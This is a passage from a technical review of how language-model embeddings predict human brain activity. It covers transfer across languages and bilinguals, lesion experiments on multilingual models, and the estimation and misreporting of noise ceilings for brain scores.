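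The same review questioned the comparison between the within-language and across-language scores. Within a language, the team seemed to have fitted and tested the regression on the same people. Across languages, they tested it on different people but had far more data to fit it with. Models that were better at predicting the next word scored higher within a language, but not across languages. That difference could come from language itself or from the two procedures. The objection affects how much of the response counts as language-specific, but it does not undermine the transfer across languages.

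Scores can also vary between languages for reasons unrelated to the brain. *Brain-LLM Alignment Tracks Training Data, Not Typology* (2026) links how well a model matches brain activity to the language that dominated its training, rather than to the type of language. If a model predicts Tamil speakers' brain activity less well than English speakers', the reason may be that it was trained on less Tamil.

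### Two languages in one brain

Studying bilingual people lets researchers compare two languages within the same person. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, scanned English-Chinese bilinguals as they read stories in each language. According to Gallant Lab's *Bilingual language processing relies on shared semantic representations* (2026), the two languages largely share representations of meaning, but each language also alters those representations in finer ways.

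Another team recorded single neurons in the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain best known for its role in memory. According to Baylor College of Medicine's *scientists discover how the brain represents meaning across different languages*, the participants were four English-Spanish bilinguals undergoing treatment for epilepsy. The relations between concepts were similar in both languages, but the languages did not use identical neurons. According to Rice University's *How do bilingual brains navigate between languages*, the brain seems to read out meaning along different directions for each language. The shared response model makes a similar assumption about different people.

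It is unclear how far these findings apply to people who speak only one language. Someone who learns Spanish through English is likely to link "dog" with "perro", and the common structure may result from that learning. The team that recorded the neurons has also raised this question.

### Disabling the part of a model that languages share

Transfer shows that the recordings share information, but not which part of a language model the predictions rely on. In *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment*, Cui, Sun and colleagues (2026) looked for that part by damaging the models. They used two sizes each of LLaMA2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral, and the same *Little Prince* recordings.

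To find the important weights, the team trained each model further on each language and multiplied every weight by its gradient. The gradient measures how much the model's error changes when the weight changes slightly, so the product estimates the effect of setting the weight to zero:

change in error ≈ −weight × gradient

Weights with large values in all three languages formed the shared core. The team set the top 1 per cent of these weights, spread over all the layers, to zero and fitted new encoding models using the damaged models' embeddings. Averaged over the whole brain, the correlation with brain activity fell by 60.32 per cent. The losses were largest in the temporal and inferior frontal language areas, and smaller for French than for English and Chinese.

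The damage did far more than remove a common representation of meaning. It raised the smaller Qwen model's perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 6.75 to about 3.8 million. A perplexity of 7 is equivalent to choosing at random among seven tokens, so the damaged model did worse than if it had treated all of the roughly 150,000 tokens in its vocabulary as equally likely. Under almost any account of the match between models and brains, a model this damaged should score lower.

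As a control, Cui and colleagues also removed weights at random, but they accept that this does not fully separate the loss of specific features from general breakdown. They suggest removing different proportions of the core and comparing models that have lost the same amount of language ability in different ways. The result is also partly circular. The team chose weights that matter in English, Chinese and French, so it would have been surprising if removing them had spoiled the predictions in only one of those languages.

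After the damage, a model that could no longer predict text at all still kept about 40 per cent of its correlation with brain activity. A correlation of 0.10, for example, would have fallen to 0.04, which explains only about a sixth as much variance. The remaining correlation presumably comes from simple properties of the text, such as which words recur and how long the sentences are, because even badly distorted embeddings can preserve these.

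The smaller lesions are better evidence. When the team removed weights that mattered mainly for one language, the models still worked and kept the three languages apart, but predictions got worse, mostly for native speakers of that language. Removing English or French weights also affected predictions for the other of these two languages more than predictions for Chinese. A general breakdown would not easily produce this pattern, which suggests that the models' match with the brain has a language-specific part as well as a shared one.

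### Sound, single words and whole sentences

Sound accounts for some of what transfers between languages. Zada and colleagues repeated their analysis of *The Little Prince* with Whisper, a network that transcribes speech in about 100 languages. One part of Whisper processes the audio and another produces the text. Embeddings from the audio part predicted activity across languages in the early auditory cortex and in some prefrontal and medial areas. Embeddings from the text part predicted it better in the inferior frontal gyrus, the temporoparietal cortex and the precuneus.

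English, French and Chinese share 19 of the 63 speech sounds that occur in at least one of them. Classifiers trained to detect these shared sounds from Whisper's embeddings in one language also worked in the other two. They were more accurate with the last audio layer than with the first, so the network seems to build a description of speech that is partly independent of the language. Intonation may contribute too, if a question or an exclamation has a similar melody in all three versions.

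For models that take in audio, simple features of the speech may explain most of the match with brain responses. Mesgarani (2026), in *Interpretable embeddings of speech explain and enhance the brain encoding performance*, compared three speech networks with simple descriptions of a podcast's audio, speech sounds, grammar and meaning. These features accounted for most of what the networks predicted in ECoG recordings. The networks also captured some information about meaning that lower-level features could not explain, and larger networks captured more of it.

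If the common part is meaning, it could be the meaning of single words rather than of whole sentences. Translation preserves both, so none of the transfer tests between languages can separate them. A 2026 study of three languages, which The Brief (2026) summarises, attributes the match to correspondences between word meanings and not to shared computation.

Sentences with the same words in a different order can help separate the meanings of words from how people combine them. "The dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" differ only in who did what to whom. Dolan (2026), in *Human brains track who did what to whom*, reports on an fMRI study in which language models organised such sentences quite differently from brains. If so, transfer through a language model may miss part of what people share. Two listeners could represent who bit whom in the same way as each other, but a regression can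 find this only if the embeddings contain it in a usable form. The cross-language experiments therefore provide good evidence that people share something close to the meanings of words and the topic of a passage, but much less evidence about how people combine those words.

### Sentences on which language models agree

Separately trained language models also resemble one another, as the three versions of BERT did. *Universality of representation in biological and artificial neural networks*, a preprint by Eghbal Hosseini and colleagues, tests whether the features models share are the ones that match the brain.

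Two models' embeddings have different axes, so their numbers are not directly comparable, but researchers can compare which sentences each model places close together. Most models arrange some sets of sentences similarly, but in other sets one model may place two sentences side by side while another places them far apart. Hosseini and colleagues developed a method for finding sets with high and low agreement between models, and compared the models with brain responses to each. The models matched the brain better on the high-agreement sets. The same was true of vision models and images.

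This design has the advantage that only the sentences change, while the models stay the same. In a comparison of good models with bad ones, the models may also differ in size, training data and much else.

Part of the effect follows from arithmetic. Suppose that *n* models each describe how far apart the sentences in a set are, and that the average correlation between two models' descriptions is *ρ*. Their average correlation with any other description, including the brain's, cannot exceed

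√((1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) ÷ *n*)

For ten models with *ρ* = 0.8, the limit on their average score is 0.91. With *ρ* = 0.1, it is 0.44. Low agreement lowers the limit because models that contradict one another cannot all match the brain. A fitted regression can exceed this limit because it can pick out a different part of each model. High agreement does not guarantee a high score, since ten models can agree with one another and all fail to match the brain. The result is informative because it shows that the brain tends to match the models where they agree.

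The two kinds of sentences may also differ in how reliably people respond to them. If the high-agreement sentences have vivid, clearly different topics, they may produce stronger and more consistent brain responses, which any reasonable model would predict better. Hosseini and colleagues examined which features distinguish the two sets, but a more direct test would be to measure how well one person's brain responses predict another's on each set. If the predictions were equally good on both, reliability could not explain why the models did worse on one.

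Research on vision has gone further in locating the common features inside the networks. Chen and Bonner (2025), in *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, found that the dimensions shared by many networks are also the most similar to human brain responses. Reducing each network to fewer than ten of these dimensions had little effect on its similarity to the brain. *Characterizing Universal Object Representations Across Vision Models* compares 162 networks with recordings from a monkey's visual cortex. Networks with more universal dimensions predicted the recordings better, with a correlation of 0.74 across networks. The small number of dimensions resembles Paris and Finn's result for language, although they selected their dimensions by how well they predicted brain responses rather than by agreement between models.

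Researchers disagree about whether features that networks do not share matter. At CCN (2025), a conference on computational neuroscience, proponents and critics of universal representation debated, among other questions, whether such features are necessarily misaligned with the brain. The brain could still use a feature that only one network has learned.

Agreement between language models does not show that meaning is what they share. Most of these models have learned from overlapping collections of text by similar methods, and all of them can detect word frequency and sentence length. Brains respond to these properties too. Sentences that differ clearly in length or in how rare their words are could therefore produce high agreement between models, and between models and brains, whatever the sentences mean.

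## Estimating the highest score a model could reach

Researchers judge a model's brain score against the noise ceiling, the score a perfect model would get. They cannot observe the ceiling, so they estimate it, either by playing the same story to one person several times or by comparing several people who each heard it once. The two methods give different ceilings no matter how much data researchers collect, and a model can score above one estimate and well below the other.

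### What a perfect model would score

Suppose a researcher could use any function of the story, however complicated, to predict a voxel's activity. A blog post, *Estimating noise ceilings for the Pearson correlation coefficient* (2026), contains a proof of which function would do best. Because no function of the story can predict the noise, only the listener's repeatable response matters, meaning the average of what the voxel would do if the same person could hear the story endlessly under the same conditions. The best prediction is a copy of this response, and its scale and mean make no difference to the correlation. The noise ceiling is the correlation between this copy and the recording:

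noise ceiling = √(variance of the repeatable response ÷ variance of the recording)

The ratio under the square root is the recording's reliability. The term comes from psychological testing, where it means the share of the variation in test scores that reflects real differences between people.

In the three-part description that Nastase and colleagues give of a recording, the repeatable response includes both the response common to all listeners and whatever part of this listener's personal response recurs. Suppose that in one voxel the common response makes up 0.20 of the variance, the personal response 0.15 and noise 0.65, and that the whole personal response recurs. If everyone else's recordings have the same proportions, these are the correlations with this listener's recording:

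| Predictor | Calculation | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| One other person | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Average of ten other people | 0.20 ÷ √(0.20 + 0.80/10) | 0.38 |
| Average of infinitely many other people | √0.20 | 0.45 |
| Perfect model of this person | √(0.20 + 0.15) | 0.59 |

A single other person's recording predicts poorly partly because, unlike a model's embeddings, it contains measurement noise. *A task-general connectivity model reveals variation in convergence of cortical inputs* accounts in the same way for noise in both the predictor and the predicted activity when predicting activity in the cerebellum from recordings of the cortex. In the example, averaging ten people's recordings raises the common response's share of the predictor's variance from 0.20 to 0.71, and the correlation to √(0.20 × 0.71), or 0.38.

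Suppose that a language model's predictions correlate with the listener's recording at 0.40. This is higher than the correlation for the average of ten other people's brain responses, but lower than both 0.45 and 0.59. An average of 16 people would have matched the model's score, and an average of more people would have exceeded it, even with the same model and listener.

### Predicting one listener or modelling what people share

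The within-person ceiling of 0.59 is the right limit for researchers who want to predict this listener's brain activity. An encoding model has separate weights for each person, so it can in principle predict personal responses as well as shared ones. If one listener follows the characters more closely than others do, the regression can give more weight to the embedding features that describe characters. The model's score of 0.40 is 68 per cent of this ceiling.

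Researchers who want to model what people have in common need the between-person ceiling, which is 0.45 with unlimited listeners. This is the highest correlation with one person's recording that the common response alone could produce. The model's score is 89 per cent of this ceiling, but the model does not necessarily capture 89 per cent of what people share, because some of the score could come from predicting the listener's personal response. A model that predicted the personal response perfectly and the common response not at all would score √0.15, or 0.39, which is 87 per cent of the ceiling.

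A better way to study the common response is to predict the average of several listeners' recordings. Averaging over ten listeners reduces both the personal responses and the noise, and a perfect model of the common response would correlate with this average at 0.85. Researchers can also fit the regression to some people and test it on others, as in the experiments on transfer between speakers, listeners and languages.

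In *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores*, Maier, Gruaz and colleagues (2026) count everything reproducible in a person's response as signal, because this matches how researchers normally use encoding models. They point out that a study of whether a model is "brain-like" should count only the signals that most people share, which would lower the ceiling. Papers that report a percentage of the ceiling therefore need to state whether it includes all reproducible signals or only the shared ones.

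### Repeating the story to the same person

The split-half method goes back to 1910, when the psychologists Charles Spearman and William Brown separately worked out how the reliability of a test depends on its length. If a test has reliability *ρ*, a test with *k* times as many comparable questions has reliability

*kρ* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*)

Neuroscientists replace the questions with repeated presentations of a stimulus. They divide the recordings at random into two halves, average each half and correlate the two averages. This correlation, *r*, is the reliability of half the data. Setting *k* to 2 gives the reliability of all the data, and taking the square root turns it into a ceiling:

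split-half ceiling = √(2*r* ÷ (1 + *r*))

They repeat this for many random splits, because a single split can give a high or low value by chance. Maier and colleagues recommend averaging over the splits before taking the square root.

If the listener in the example hears the story twice and the two recordings correlate at 0.35, the formula gives a ceiling of 0.72 for the average of the two recordings. The ceiling for a single recording is √0.35, or 0.59, with no correction for length. The ceiling for the average is higher because averaging two recordings halves the noise variance. The ceiling has to match the data used to test the model. Dividing a score of 0.40 on single recordings by 0.72 would give 56 per cent instead of 68.

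The across-trial variance method avoids splitting the data. It uses the variance over time of the average of *n* recordings, *V*, and the noise variance of a single recording, *N*. Researchers estimate *N* from how much the recordings differ from one another at each moment:

across-trial ceiling = √((*V* − *N*/*n*) ÷ *V*)

In the example, the average of the recordings from ten hearings has a variance of 0.35 + 0.65/10 = 0.415, of which 0.065 is noise. The ceiling for this average is √(0.35 ÷ 0.415), or 0.92. To estimate *N* correctly, researchers must subtract each recording's mean over time, then divide the squared differences between recordings by *n* − 1. Dividing by *n* underestimates the noise and therefore overestimates the ceiling.

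Schoppe, Harper and colleagues developed this approach for recordings of sensory neurons in *Measuring the Performance of Neural Models* (2016). They built on work by Maneesh Sahani and Jennifer Linden, who had separated a neuron's response into signal power and noise power and measured a model's success by the share of signal power it explains. That measure has no lower limit. In one demonstration by Schoppe and colleagues, a prediction that followed the main peaks of a neuron's activity still scored −39 per cent. They therefore recommended dividing the correlation by its ceiling instead.

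For language, Antonello, Vaidya and Huth (2023), in *Scaling laws for language encoding models in fMRI*, used a test story with ten repeats. They calculated the ceiling as

1 ÷ √(1 + *N*/(*nS*))

where *S* is the variance of the repeatable response. This is the across-trial formula in another form, and it also gives 0.92 for the example.

In *Methods for computing the maximum performance of computational models of fMRI responses*, Lage-Castellanos, Valente and colleagues (2019) tested ways to estimate the highest score a model could reach, using simulated fMRI data with a known ceiling. Both the split-half method and a method based on the variance between scanner runs came close to that ceiling, even when the noise was correlated over time. Methods that assumed the noise was independent over time underestimated the noise and set the ceiling too high. The split-half estimates varied more across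 simulations.

The team also compared the two methods on real scans of ten people listening to 168 short sounds, six times each. The split-half method gave slightly higher ceilings for all ten people. The team suggests that six runs may be too few to measure the variance well, or that the repetitions were not fully independent. The true ceiling is unknown for real data, so it isn't possible to tell from these scans which estimate was closer.

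These methods suit sounds that last a second or two better than stories, because people already know a story when they hear it again. Nastase and colleagues warn that people get used to a stimulus, and that some personal responses may occur at different times on each hearing. If only half of the personal response in the example recurred, the two recordings would correlate at 0.275 and the estimated ceiling would fall from 0.59 to 0.52. Whether the ceiling should include the missing part depends on its cause. A model could predict surprise at a plot twist, which fades on the second hearing, but it could not predict a daydream set off by the story.

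### When researchers mistake a reliability for a maximum correlation

A perfect model's predictions would correlate at 0.59 with a recording of the listener in the example, even though two recordings of that listener correlate at only 0.35. The model's correlation is higher because its predictions contain no noise, whereas both recordings contain some.

In *How Much Variance Does Your Model Explain?* (2025), van Bree, Styrnal and Hebart examine this mistake. Researchers calculate split-half reliability as a correlation, but it is the maximum share of variance a model can explain. The maximum correlation is the square root of the reliability.

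The same score of 0.40 looks very different depending on the denominator:

| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| Correlation ÷ maximum correlation: 0.40 ÷ 0.59 | 68% |
| Variance explained ÷ maximum variance: 0.16 ÷ 0.35 | 46% |
| Correlation ÷ maximum variance: 0.40 ÷ 0.35 | 114% |

The first two results are correct and describe the same performance in different units. The third mixes the units, which makes a mediocre model look better than a perfect one.

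Dividing by the reliability instead of its square root inflates the result by a factor of one over that square root. The factor is only 1.05 for recordings with a reliability of 0.9, but it rises to 1.7 for a reliability of 0.35 and 3.2 for 0.1. The error is therefore largest for noisy recordings, which include most fMRI recordings of people listening to stories. Van Bree and colleagues systematically analyzed the literature and concluded that the mistaken reading is the most common one. Maier and colleagues also list the missing square root among the usual pitfalls, but add that researchers should leave out the square root when they measure a model's success by *R*².

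A similar confusion can arise even when the division is correct. *TRIBE* (2025), which describes a model that predicts brain responses to films, reports an average ratio of 0.54 between the model's correlation and the ceiling, and treats this as 54 per cent of the explainable variance. The ratio has to be squared to give a share of variance, which makes it about 29 per cent. In *Explanations of Large Language Models Explain Language Representations in the Brain* (2025), Rahimi, Yaghoobzadeh and Daliri avoided this mistake by squaring the ceiling before dividing the explained variance by it.

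### Using other people's recordings

Most participants in language experiments hear each story only once, so researchers cannot estimate a within-person ceiling. Instead, they estimate the ceiling from other listeners' responses, using one of three main methods.

The simplest estimate is the leave-one-out correlation between each person's brain responses and the average of everyone else's. Rahimi and colleagues calculated it separately for five consecutive parts of a story, then averaged the results over parts and people. With eleven people, the leave-one-out correlation in the example is 0.38.

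The trial-to-mean correlation includes the person in the average:

trial-to-mean = *r*(*x*ᵢ, average of everyone, including *x*ᵢ)

This raises the result, because the person's own noise now appears on both sides. With eleven people, the correlation in the example is 0.52.

Some researchers use the leave-one-out correlation as a lower bound on the ceiling and the trial-to-mean correlation as an upper bound. This works for repeated recordings of one person. If the listener in the example heard the story ten times, the leave-one-out correlation would be 0.54 and the trial-to-mean correlation 0.64, with the true ceiling of 0.59 between them. With eleven different people, however, both correlations are below 0.59, and both approach 0.45 as the group grows. A trial-to-mean correlation across people is therefore not an upper bound on how well a model could predict one person.

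The two bounds are also common in representational similarity analysis, which compares how far apart a model and a brain place each pair of stimuli. *Topological Representational Similarity Analysis in Brains and Beyond* (2024) describes them for a model that makes a single prediction for everybody. The problem does not arise there because such a model cannot adapt to responses particular to one person, whereas an encoding model with separate weights for each person can.

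Leave-one-out prediction is the method Schrimpf and colleagues introduced in 2021. They fit a regression that predicts a voxel in one person from all the voxels of a group of other people, much as an encoding model predicts it from an embedding. They repeat this with groups of different sizes, then fit a curve to the scores and read off its limit for infinitely many people:

score with *n* people = limit × (1 − e^(−*n*/*τ*))

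The constant *τ* sets how quickly the curve levels off. Because the regression can use any voxel, it can handle differences in functional topography. In the earlier example of swapped dialogue and place voxels, where the leave-one-out correlation is zero, a regression would predict the first listener's dialogue signal perfectly from the second listener's other voxel.

The method's weakness is that its exponential curve flattens too early. Suppose scores improve with group size as the leave-one-out correlation does in the example, from 0.20 with one other person to 0.38 with ten. The best-fitting curve levels off at about 0.36, which is below the score already reached with ten people and well below the true limit of 0.45. Averaging out noise makes scores rise slowly over a wide range of group sizes, and an exponential curve cannot fit that rise.

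### What happens when people's responses differ

Maier and colleagues worked out how far each estimator is from the true ceiling. As in the shared response model, they treat each voxel's recording as a weighted sum of underlying signals plus noise. The weights are the same in every recording if one person hears a story repeatedly under identical conditions, but they generally differ between people.

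With equal weights, the across-trial variance method gives the correct ceiling for the average recording, apart from errors that shrink as the recording gets longer. The split-half method also does this if all the recordings are equally noisy and their number is even. As the number of recordings grows, the leave-one-out correlation approaches the ceiling for a single recording from below, and the trial-to-mean correlation approaches it from above if that recording has at least half the average noise variance.

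With unequal weights, the leave-one-out and trial-to-mean correlations both approach

true ceiling × cos(this person's weights, the group's average weights)

The cosine is 1 if the two sets of weights are proportional and 0 if they share no signals. In the example, the listener's weights are √0.20 for the common response and √0.15 for the personal one, while the average of a large group has almost no weight on this listener's personal response. The cosine is therefore √(0.20 ÷ 0.35), or 0.76, which lowers the ceiling from 0.59 to 0.45. For the swapped voxels, the cosine is 0.

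Both listeners have the dialogue signal, though in swapped voxels. A between-person ceiling can therefore be too low even for researchers who care only about what people share.

The across-trial variance and split-half methods also underestimate the ceiling when the recordings come from different people, because they count differences between people as noise. This error shrinks as the number of people grows. In the example, the true ceiling for the average of three listeners is 0.73 and the across-trial estimate is 0.65. For ten listeners, they are 0.88 and 0.85.

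Of the five methods, only leave-one-out prediction can reach the true ceiling for a single recording when weights differ. To do so, the other people's voxels must together contain every signal in the target voxel, and there must be enough people to average out the noise and enough time points to fit the regression. It is hard to have enough time points because each additional person adds one predictor per voxel. The regression therefore increasingly fits noise, and the score on new data can fall as people are added. The exponential curve does not account for this. Leave-one-out prediction also cannot recover a response that occurs only in the target person.

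| Estimator | Repeated recordings of one person | Recordings of different people |
|---|---|---|
| Across-trial variance | Correct for the average | Too low, but improves with more people |
| Split-half | Correct for the average if noise levels are equal | Too low, but improves with more people |
| Leave-one-out correlation | Too low, but improves with more recordings | Too low even with unlimited people |
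| Trial-to-mean correlation | Usually too high, but improves with more recordings | Can be too high with few people, too low with many |
| Leave-one-out prediction | Too low | Too low in practice |

These results depend on four assumptions. The noise in different recordings must be independent, the signals must stay within some fixed range, and neither the noise nor its square can stay correlated with its own earlier values for long. Every physical recording meets the range condition. Slow drifts in the scanner can violate the last two conditions, but researchers usually filter out these drifts.

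The most consequential assumption is that noise is independent across recordings, because every estimator counts recurring noise as signal and sets the ceiling too high. Changes in heart rate that a scene triggers in everyone don't violate this assumption, because Maier and colleagues count them as signal that a model of the stimulus could learn to predict. That is reasonable for a limit on prediction, but part of the gap between a model's score and the ceiling may then have nothing to do with neurons.

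### How far the tests go

Maier and colleagues checked their formulas on simulated recordings from a grid of 100 voxels. Each underlying signal was strongest at one point on the grid and weaker around it. They shifted this point at random between recordings to imitate different people. They also added random fluctuations, as well as signals that occurred in only one recording and counted as noise.

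The estimators behaved as the formulas predicted, except that the across-trial and split-half estimates were too high when the true ceiling was low and there were few recordings. Both methods take a square root, so researchers replace negative values with zero. In voxels with almost no signal, this removes the estimates that are too low by chance but keeps those that are too high. In the simulations of different people, the trial-to-mean correlation fell below the true ceiling with about eight or more recordings, and leave-one-out prediction levelled off far below it.

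The team then compared the simulations with three sets of real recordings:

- fMRI of one person who saw 100 pictures 12 times each, using 1,049 voxels in the primary visual cortex.
- Electroencephalography (EEG), which measures voltages at the scalp, of one person who saw 200 pictures 80 times each.
- fMRI of 16 people watching a 48-minute episode of *Sherlock*, using voxels in the primary visual cortex and in the inferior temporal cortex, which helps to recognise objects.

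As the number of recordings increased, the estimates rose and fell much as they had in the simulations. For example, the across-trial and split-half estimates were nearly equal. For *Sherlock*, leave-one-out prediction gave higher values than the leave-one-out correlation in both regions. The prediction method may have picked up signals in other voxels, but Maier and colleagues note that it could also have averaged out noise across neighbouring voxels that respond alike.

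This support is limited because the simulated data came from the same equation as the formulas, so their agreement mainly confirms the algebra. Nobody knows the true ceiling for real brains, and the team found that many different true ceilings would produce the same curves. The tests show that the estimators can underestimate the ceiling, but not by how much in any real dataset. The two single-person datasets may not have equal weights, since the recordings came from several sessions and a picture becomes familiar after the first viewing.

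All three datasets used pictures or film and were not language datasets. People also heard dialogue in *Sherlock*, but the team analysed visual areas there too. The algebra does not depend on what people see or hear, but the size of the errors does. The errors are probably at least as large for language, because language areas differ considerably in location between people and often respond weakly to a story. Maier and colleagues list ten papers that use leave-one-out prediction, the estimator for which they could not derive a complete formula, and all ten are about language.

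### Scores above the ceiling and how to report them

When a model scores above 100 per cent, the between-person estimate may be too low, as it was for the model at 0.40 and the ten other listeners. Maier and colleagues suggest that this is why many language models have exceeded ceilings estimated by leave-one-out prediction.

Chance can have the same effect, because both the score and the ceiling are estimates. Antonello and colleagues found that noise pushed the normalised score above 1 in some voxels. The problem is worst where the ceiling is close to zero, since a small error in the ceiling then causes a large change in the ratio. In *Voxelwise Encoding Models Show That Cerebellar Language Representations Are Highly Conceptual*, the researchers worked around this by never dividing by less than 0.3. This keeps the ratios within bounds but distorts them. A voxel with a score of 0.1 and a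 true ceiling of 0.1 would come out at 33 per cent instead of 100.

Scores can also exceed the ceiling if the prediction contains noise from the recording used to test it. Papathanasiou, Achterberg and colleagues (2026), in *Task-guided cross-subject latent alignment*, compressed people's fMRI responses to pictures into a shared space and then reconstructed them. They treat values above 100 per cent as a sign that the reconstruction has kept some of the noise, and also compare reconstructions with a separate recording of the same person seeing the same picture. Leave-one-out prediction has a milder version of this problem when training and test moments are close together in time. Maier and colleagues recommend testing on continuous stretches of the recording, with a gap on either side, and filtering the training and test data separately.

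Conversely, a low percentage does not prove that a model has the wrong features. The usual ceilings account only for noise in the test data and assume unlimited data for fitting the regression. Lage-Castellanos and colleagues simulated responses from 128 features, then fitted a ridge regression with exactly those features. Its score stayed below the ceiling even with 1,260 training examples, because the penalty on large weights kept it from recovering the true weights. A real model's shortfall therefore reflects both missing features and imperfect fitting.

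Lage-Castellanos and colleagues recommend publishing both the raw score and the ceiling. A correlation of 0.1 is 50 per cent of a ceiling of 0.2, and a correlation of 0.4 is 50 per cent of a ceiling of 0.8, but the second is much stronger evidence that the model predicts anything.

For recordings of different people, every available estimate of the ceiling is at best a lower bound. Maier and colleagues advise calculating the leave-one-out correlation, leave-one-out prediction and simpler variants of it, and using the highest for each voxel. Researchers should choose the highest on separate data, since picking the best of several noisy estimates would otherwise bias the result upwards. They should then report the normalised score as an interval, from the raw score, which would be correct if the ceiling were 1, to the raw score divided by the lower bound on the ceiling, capped at 1.

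For the model that scores 0.40, the leave-one-out correlation with ten other listeners gives an interval from 0.40 to 1. With unlimited listeners, the upper end would fall to 0.89. The true value for predicting this person is 0.68, but adding listeners could not narrow the interval beyond 0.40 to 0.89. Playing the story to the same person again might narrow it further, if the second hearing were similar enough to the first.

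## How close language models come to the ceiling

In the best-known result, Schrimpf and colleagues reported in 2021 that the strongest models predicted "nearly 100% of explainable variance" in brain responses to sentences. Figures from other studies, which used different recordings and ceilings, range from 5 to 205 per cent. Most of this spread comes from the ceilings and the choice of text rather than the models.

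### The 2021 result

Schrimpf and colleagues tested 43 models, from GloVe to GPT-2 XL, on three existing datasets. In the first, ten people read short passages in an fMRI scanner, one sentence at a time. In the second, five patients with ECoG electrodes read eight-word sentences, one word at a time, and the team used the 52 sentences that all five had seen. In the third, another five people listened to stories of about five minutes each during fMRI.

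For each layer of a model, the team fitted a regression to 80 per cent of the material and predicted the responses to the rest. They took the median correlation over each participant's voxels, electrodes or brain regions, and then the median over participants. They divided the result for the model's best layer by a between-person ceiling, which they estimated by leave-one-out prediction.

GPT-2 XL had the highest scores overall. It reached close to 100 per cent of the ceiling for the passages (0.32) and the ECoG sentences (0.17), but only 32 per cent of the ceiling for the stories (0.20), which is a raw correlation of about 0.06.

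These percentages are ratios of correlations, although the paper's abstract describes them as shares of explainable variance. Squaring the ratio gives the share of variance. This makes no difference at 100 per cent but a large one for the stories, where 0.32 becomes 0.10. GPT-2 XL therefore accounted for about a tenth of the explainable variance in the story recordings, and only 0.4 per cent of all the variance.

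The ceilings were estimated from very few people. With five participants, the team could predict each one from at most four others, and had to extrapolate from those results to an unlimited number. The ECoG ceiling is also weak because the other four patients may have had no electrode near the one the team was trying to predict. GPT-2 XL may have matched this ceiling partly because the ceiling was so low.

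Maier and colleagues, including Martin Schrimpf, who led the 2021 study, have since concluded that leave-one-out prediction underestimates the ceiling. If we report the 2021 scores as the intervals they recommend, GPT-2 XL reached 32 to 100 per cent of the true ceiling for the passages, 17 to 100 per cent for the ECoG sentences, and 6 to 32 per cent for the stories.

Xie and Alanwar (2026) still repeat the original figure in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, writing that the best of these models explain "close to 100% of the explainable variance" in both fMRI and ECoG recordings. They discuss other limits of the match between models and brains, but they mention neither the low ceilings nor the 32 per cent for stories.

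The ranking of the models is more reliable than the percentages, since every model's score on a dataset is divided by the same ceiling. Models that did well on one dataset tended to do well on the others. Their scores correlated at 0.94 between two experiments with passages, at 0.63 between the passages and the stories, and at 0.50 between the passages and the ECoG sentences. Models that were better at predicting the next word also tended to have higher brain scores (*r* = 0.44), but performance on a collection of other language tasks, such as judging whether a sentence is grammatical, showed no such correlation.

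### A model that beats the ceiling

*Brains and algorithms partially converge in natural language processing* (Caucheteux and King, 2022) used a much larger group of 102 participants, who read isolated Dutch sentences of 9 to 15 words for an hour during fMRI and another hour during MEG. To estimate a between-person ceiling, Caucheteux and King predicted each person's responses from those of all the others. They call this a "shared response model", but it is not the SRM of Chen and colleagues.

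Embeddings from a middle layer of a 12-layer language model gave an average correlation of 0.048 for fMRI, against a ceiling of 0.060, and 0.041 for MEG, against a ceiling of 0.020. The correlations are low partly because they are averages over the whole brain, or over every sensor and moment, and partly because each one is for a single unrepeated recording.

The fMRI result, at 80 per cent of the ceiling, looks like that of a good model falling somewhat short. For the MEG result, at 205 per cent, the ceiling must have been far too low, because otherwise the model would have explained more than four times as much variance as any model could. Even untrained networks had an average score of 0.018, almost as high as the score for the other people.

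Noise in the other people's recordings can produce such a result, especially when the signal is weak. If the common response makes up only 1 per cent of the variance in each person's MEG recording, the average of 20 other people's recordings correlates with one person's at 0.04. A model could match that correlation by capturing a sixth of the variance in the common response. In real MEG data, other people's recordings are even worse predictors, because a given sensor picks up a different mixture of sources in each head.

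The regression adds a second handicap, because it has to estimate its weights from limited data. If the predictors could explain a share *R*² of the variance with perfectly chosen weights, an ordinary regression with *p* predictors and *n* training examples will achieve a correlation on new data of roughly

*R*² ÷ √(*R*² + (1 − *R*²) × *p*/*n*)

The last term is the error in the estimated weights, which grows with the number of predictors. With 1,000 training examples, other people's recordings that could explain 4 per cent of the variance using 100 predictors would score about 0.11, while a model that could explain only 3 per cent using 20 predictors would score about 0.13. The model would appear to exceed the ceiling although it contains less of the relevant information. Ridge regression reduces the disadvantage of having more predictors but does not remove it.

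A score above a between-person ceiling is therefore evidence only that the model's features are less noisy, or easier to fit, than the recordings of those particular people, not that the model contains more information about a brain than other brains do.

### One average response to each sentence

Researchers can raise the ceiling by averaging out more noise. In *Driving and suppressing the human language network using large language models*, Tuckute, Sathe and colleagues (2024) had five people read 1,000 six-word sentences during fMRI. For each sentence, they averaged the response over all the voxels in each person's language network and then over the five people. An encoding model based on GPT-2 XL predicted these averages for new sentences with a correlation of 0.38, compared with a ceiling of 0.56 estimated from how consistently the participants responded.

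The ratio is 0.68, or 46 per cent in terms of variance. Because the raw correlation is much higher than in most fMRI studies, this result depends less on small errors in the ceiling. But the ceiling is still likely to be too low, since the calculation counts real differences between the five people as noise. Another reason the target is easy is that a model has to predict only how strongly the network responds as a whole, not the pattern of activity within it.

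The team then used the encoding model to pick new sentences that should produce especially strong or weak responses, and these had the predicted effect in new participants. This test doesn't need a ceiling. It shows that the model's predictions hold for unusual sentences that produce extreme responses, which a correlation over ordinary sentences cannot show.

### Whether larger models score higher

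GPT-2 XL has 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, and later models have many times more. Researchers can compare two models on the same recordings without knowing the ceiling, because dividing both scores by it doesn't change their ratio.

In *Scaling laws for language encoding models in fMRI*, scores rose with the logarithm of model size between 125 million and 30 billion parameters. The total gain, averaged over three people, was about 15 per cent, enough to raise a score of 0.20 to 0.23. The largest model was 240 times the size of the smallest, so each tenfold increase added only about 6 per cent. In the podcast study by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, GPT-2 XL reached two thirds of the correlation achieved by seven other listeners. If the same rate applied there, closing the gap would take about eight more tenfold increases in model size.

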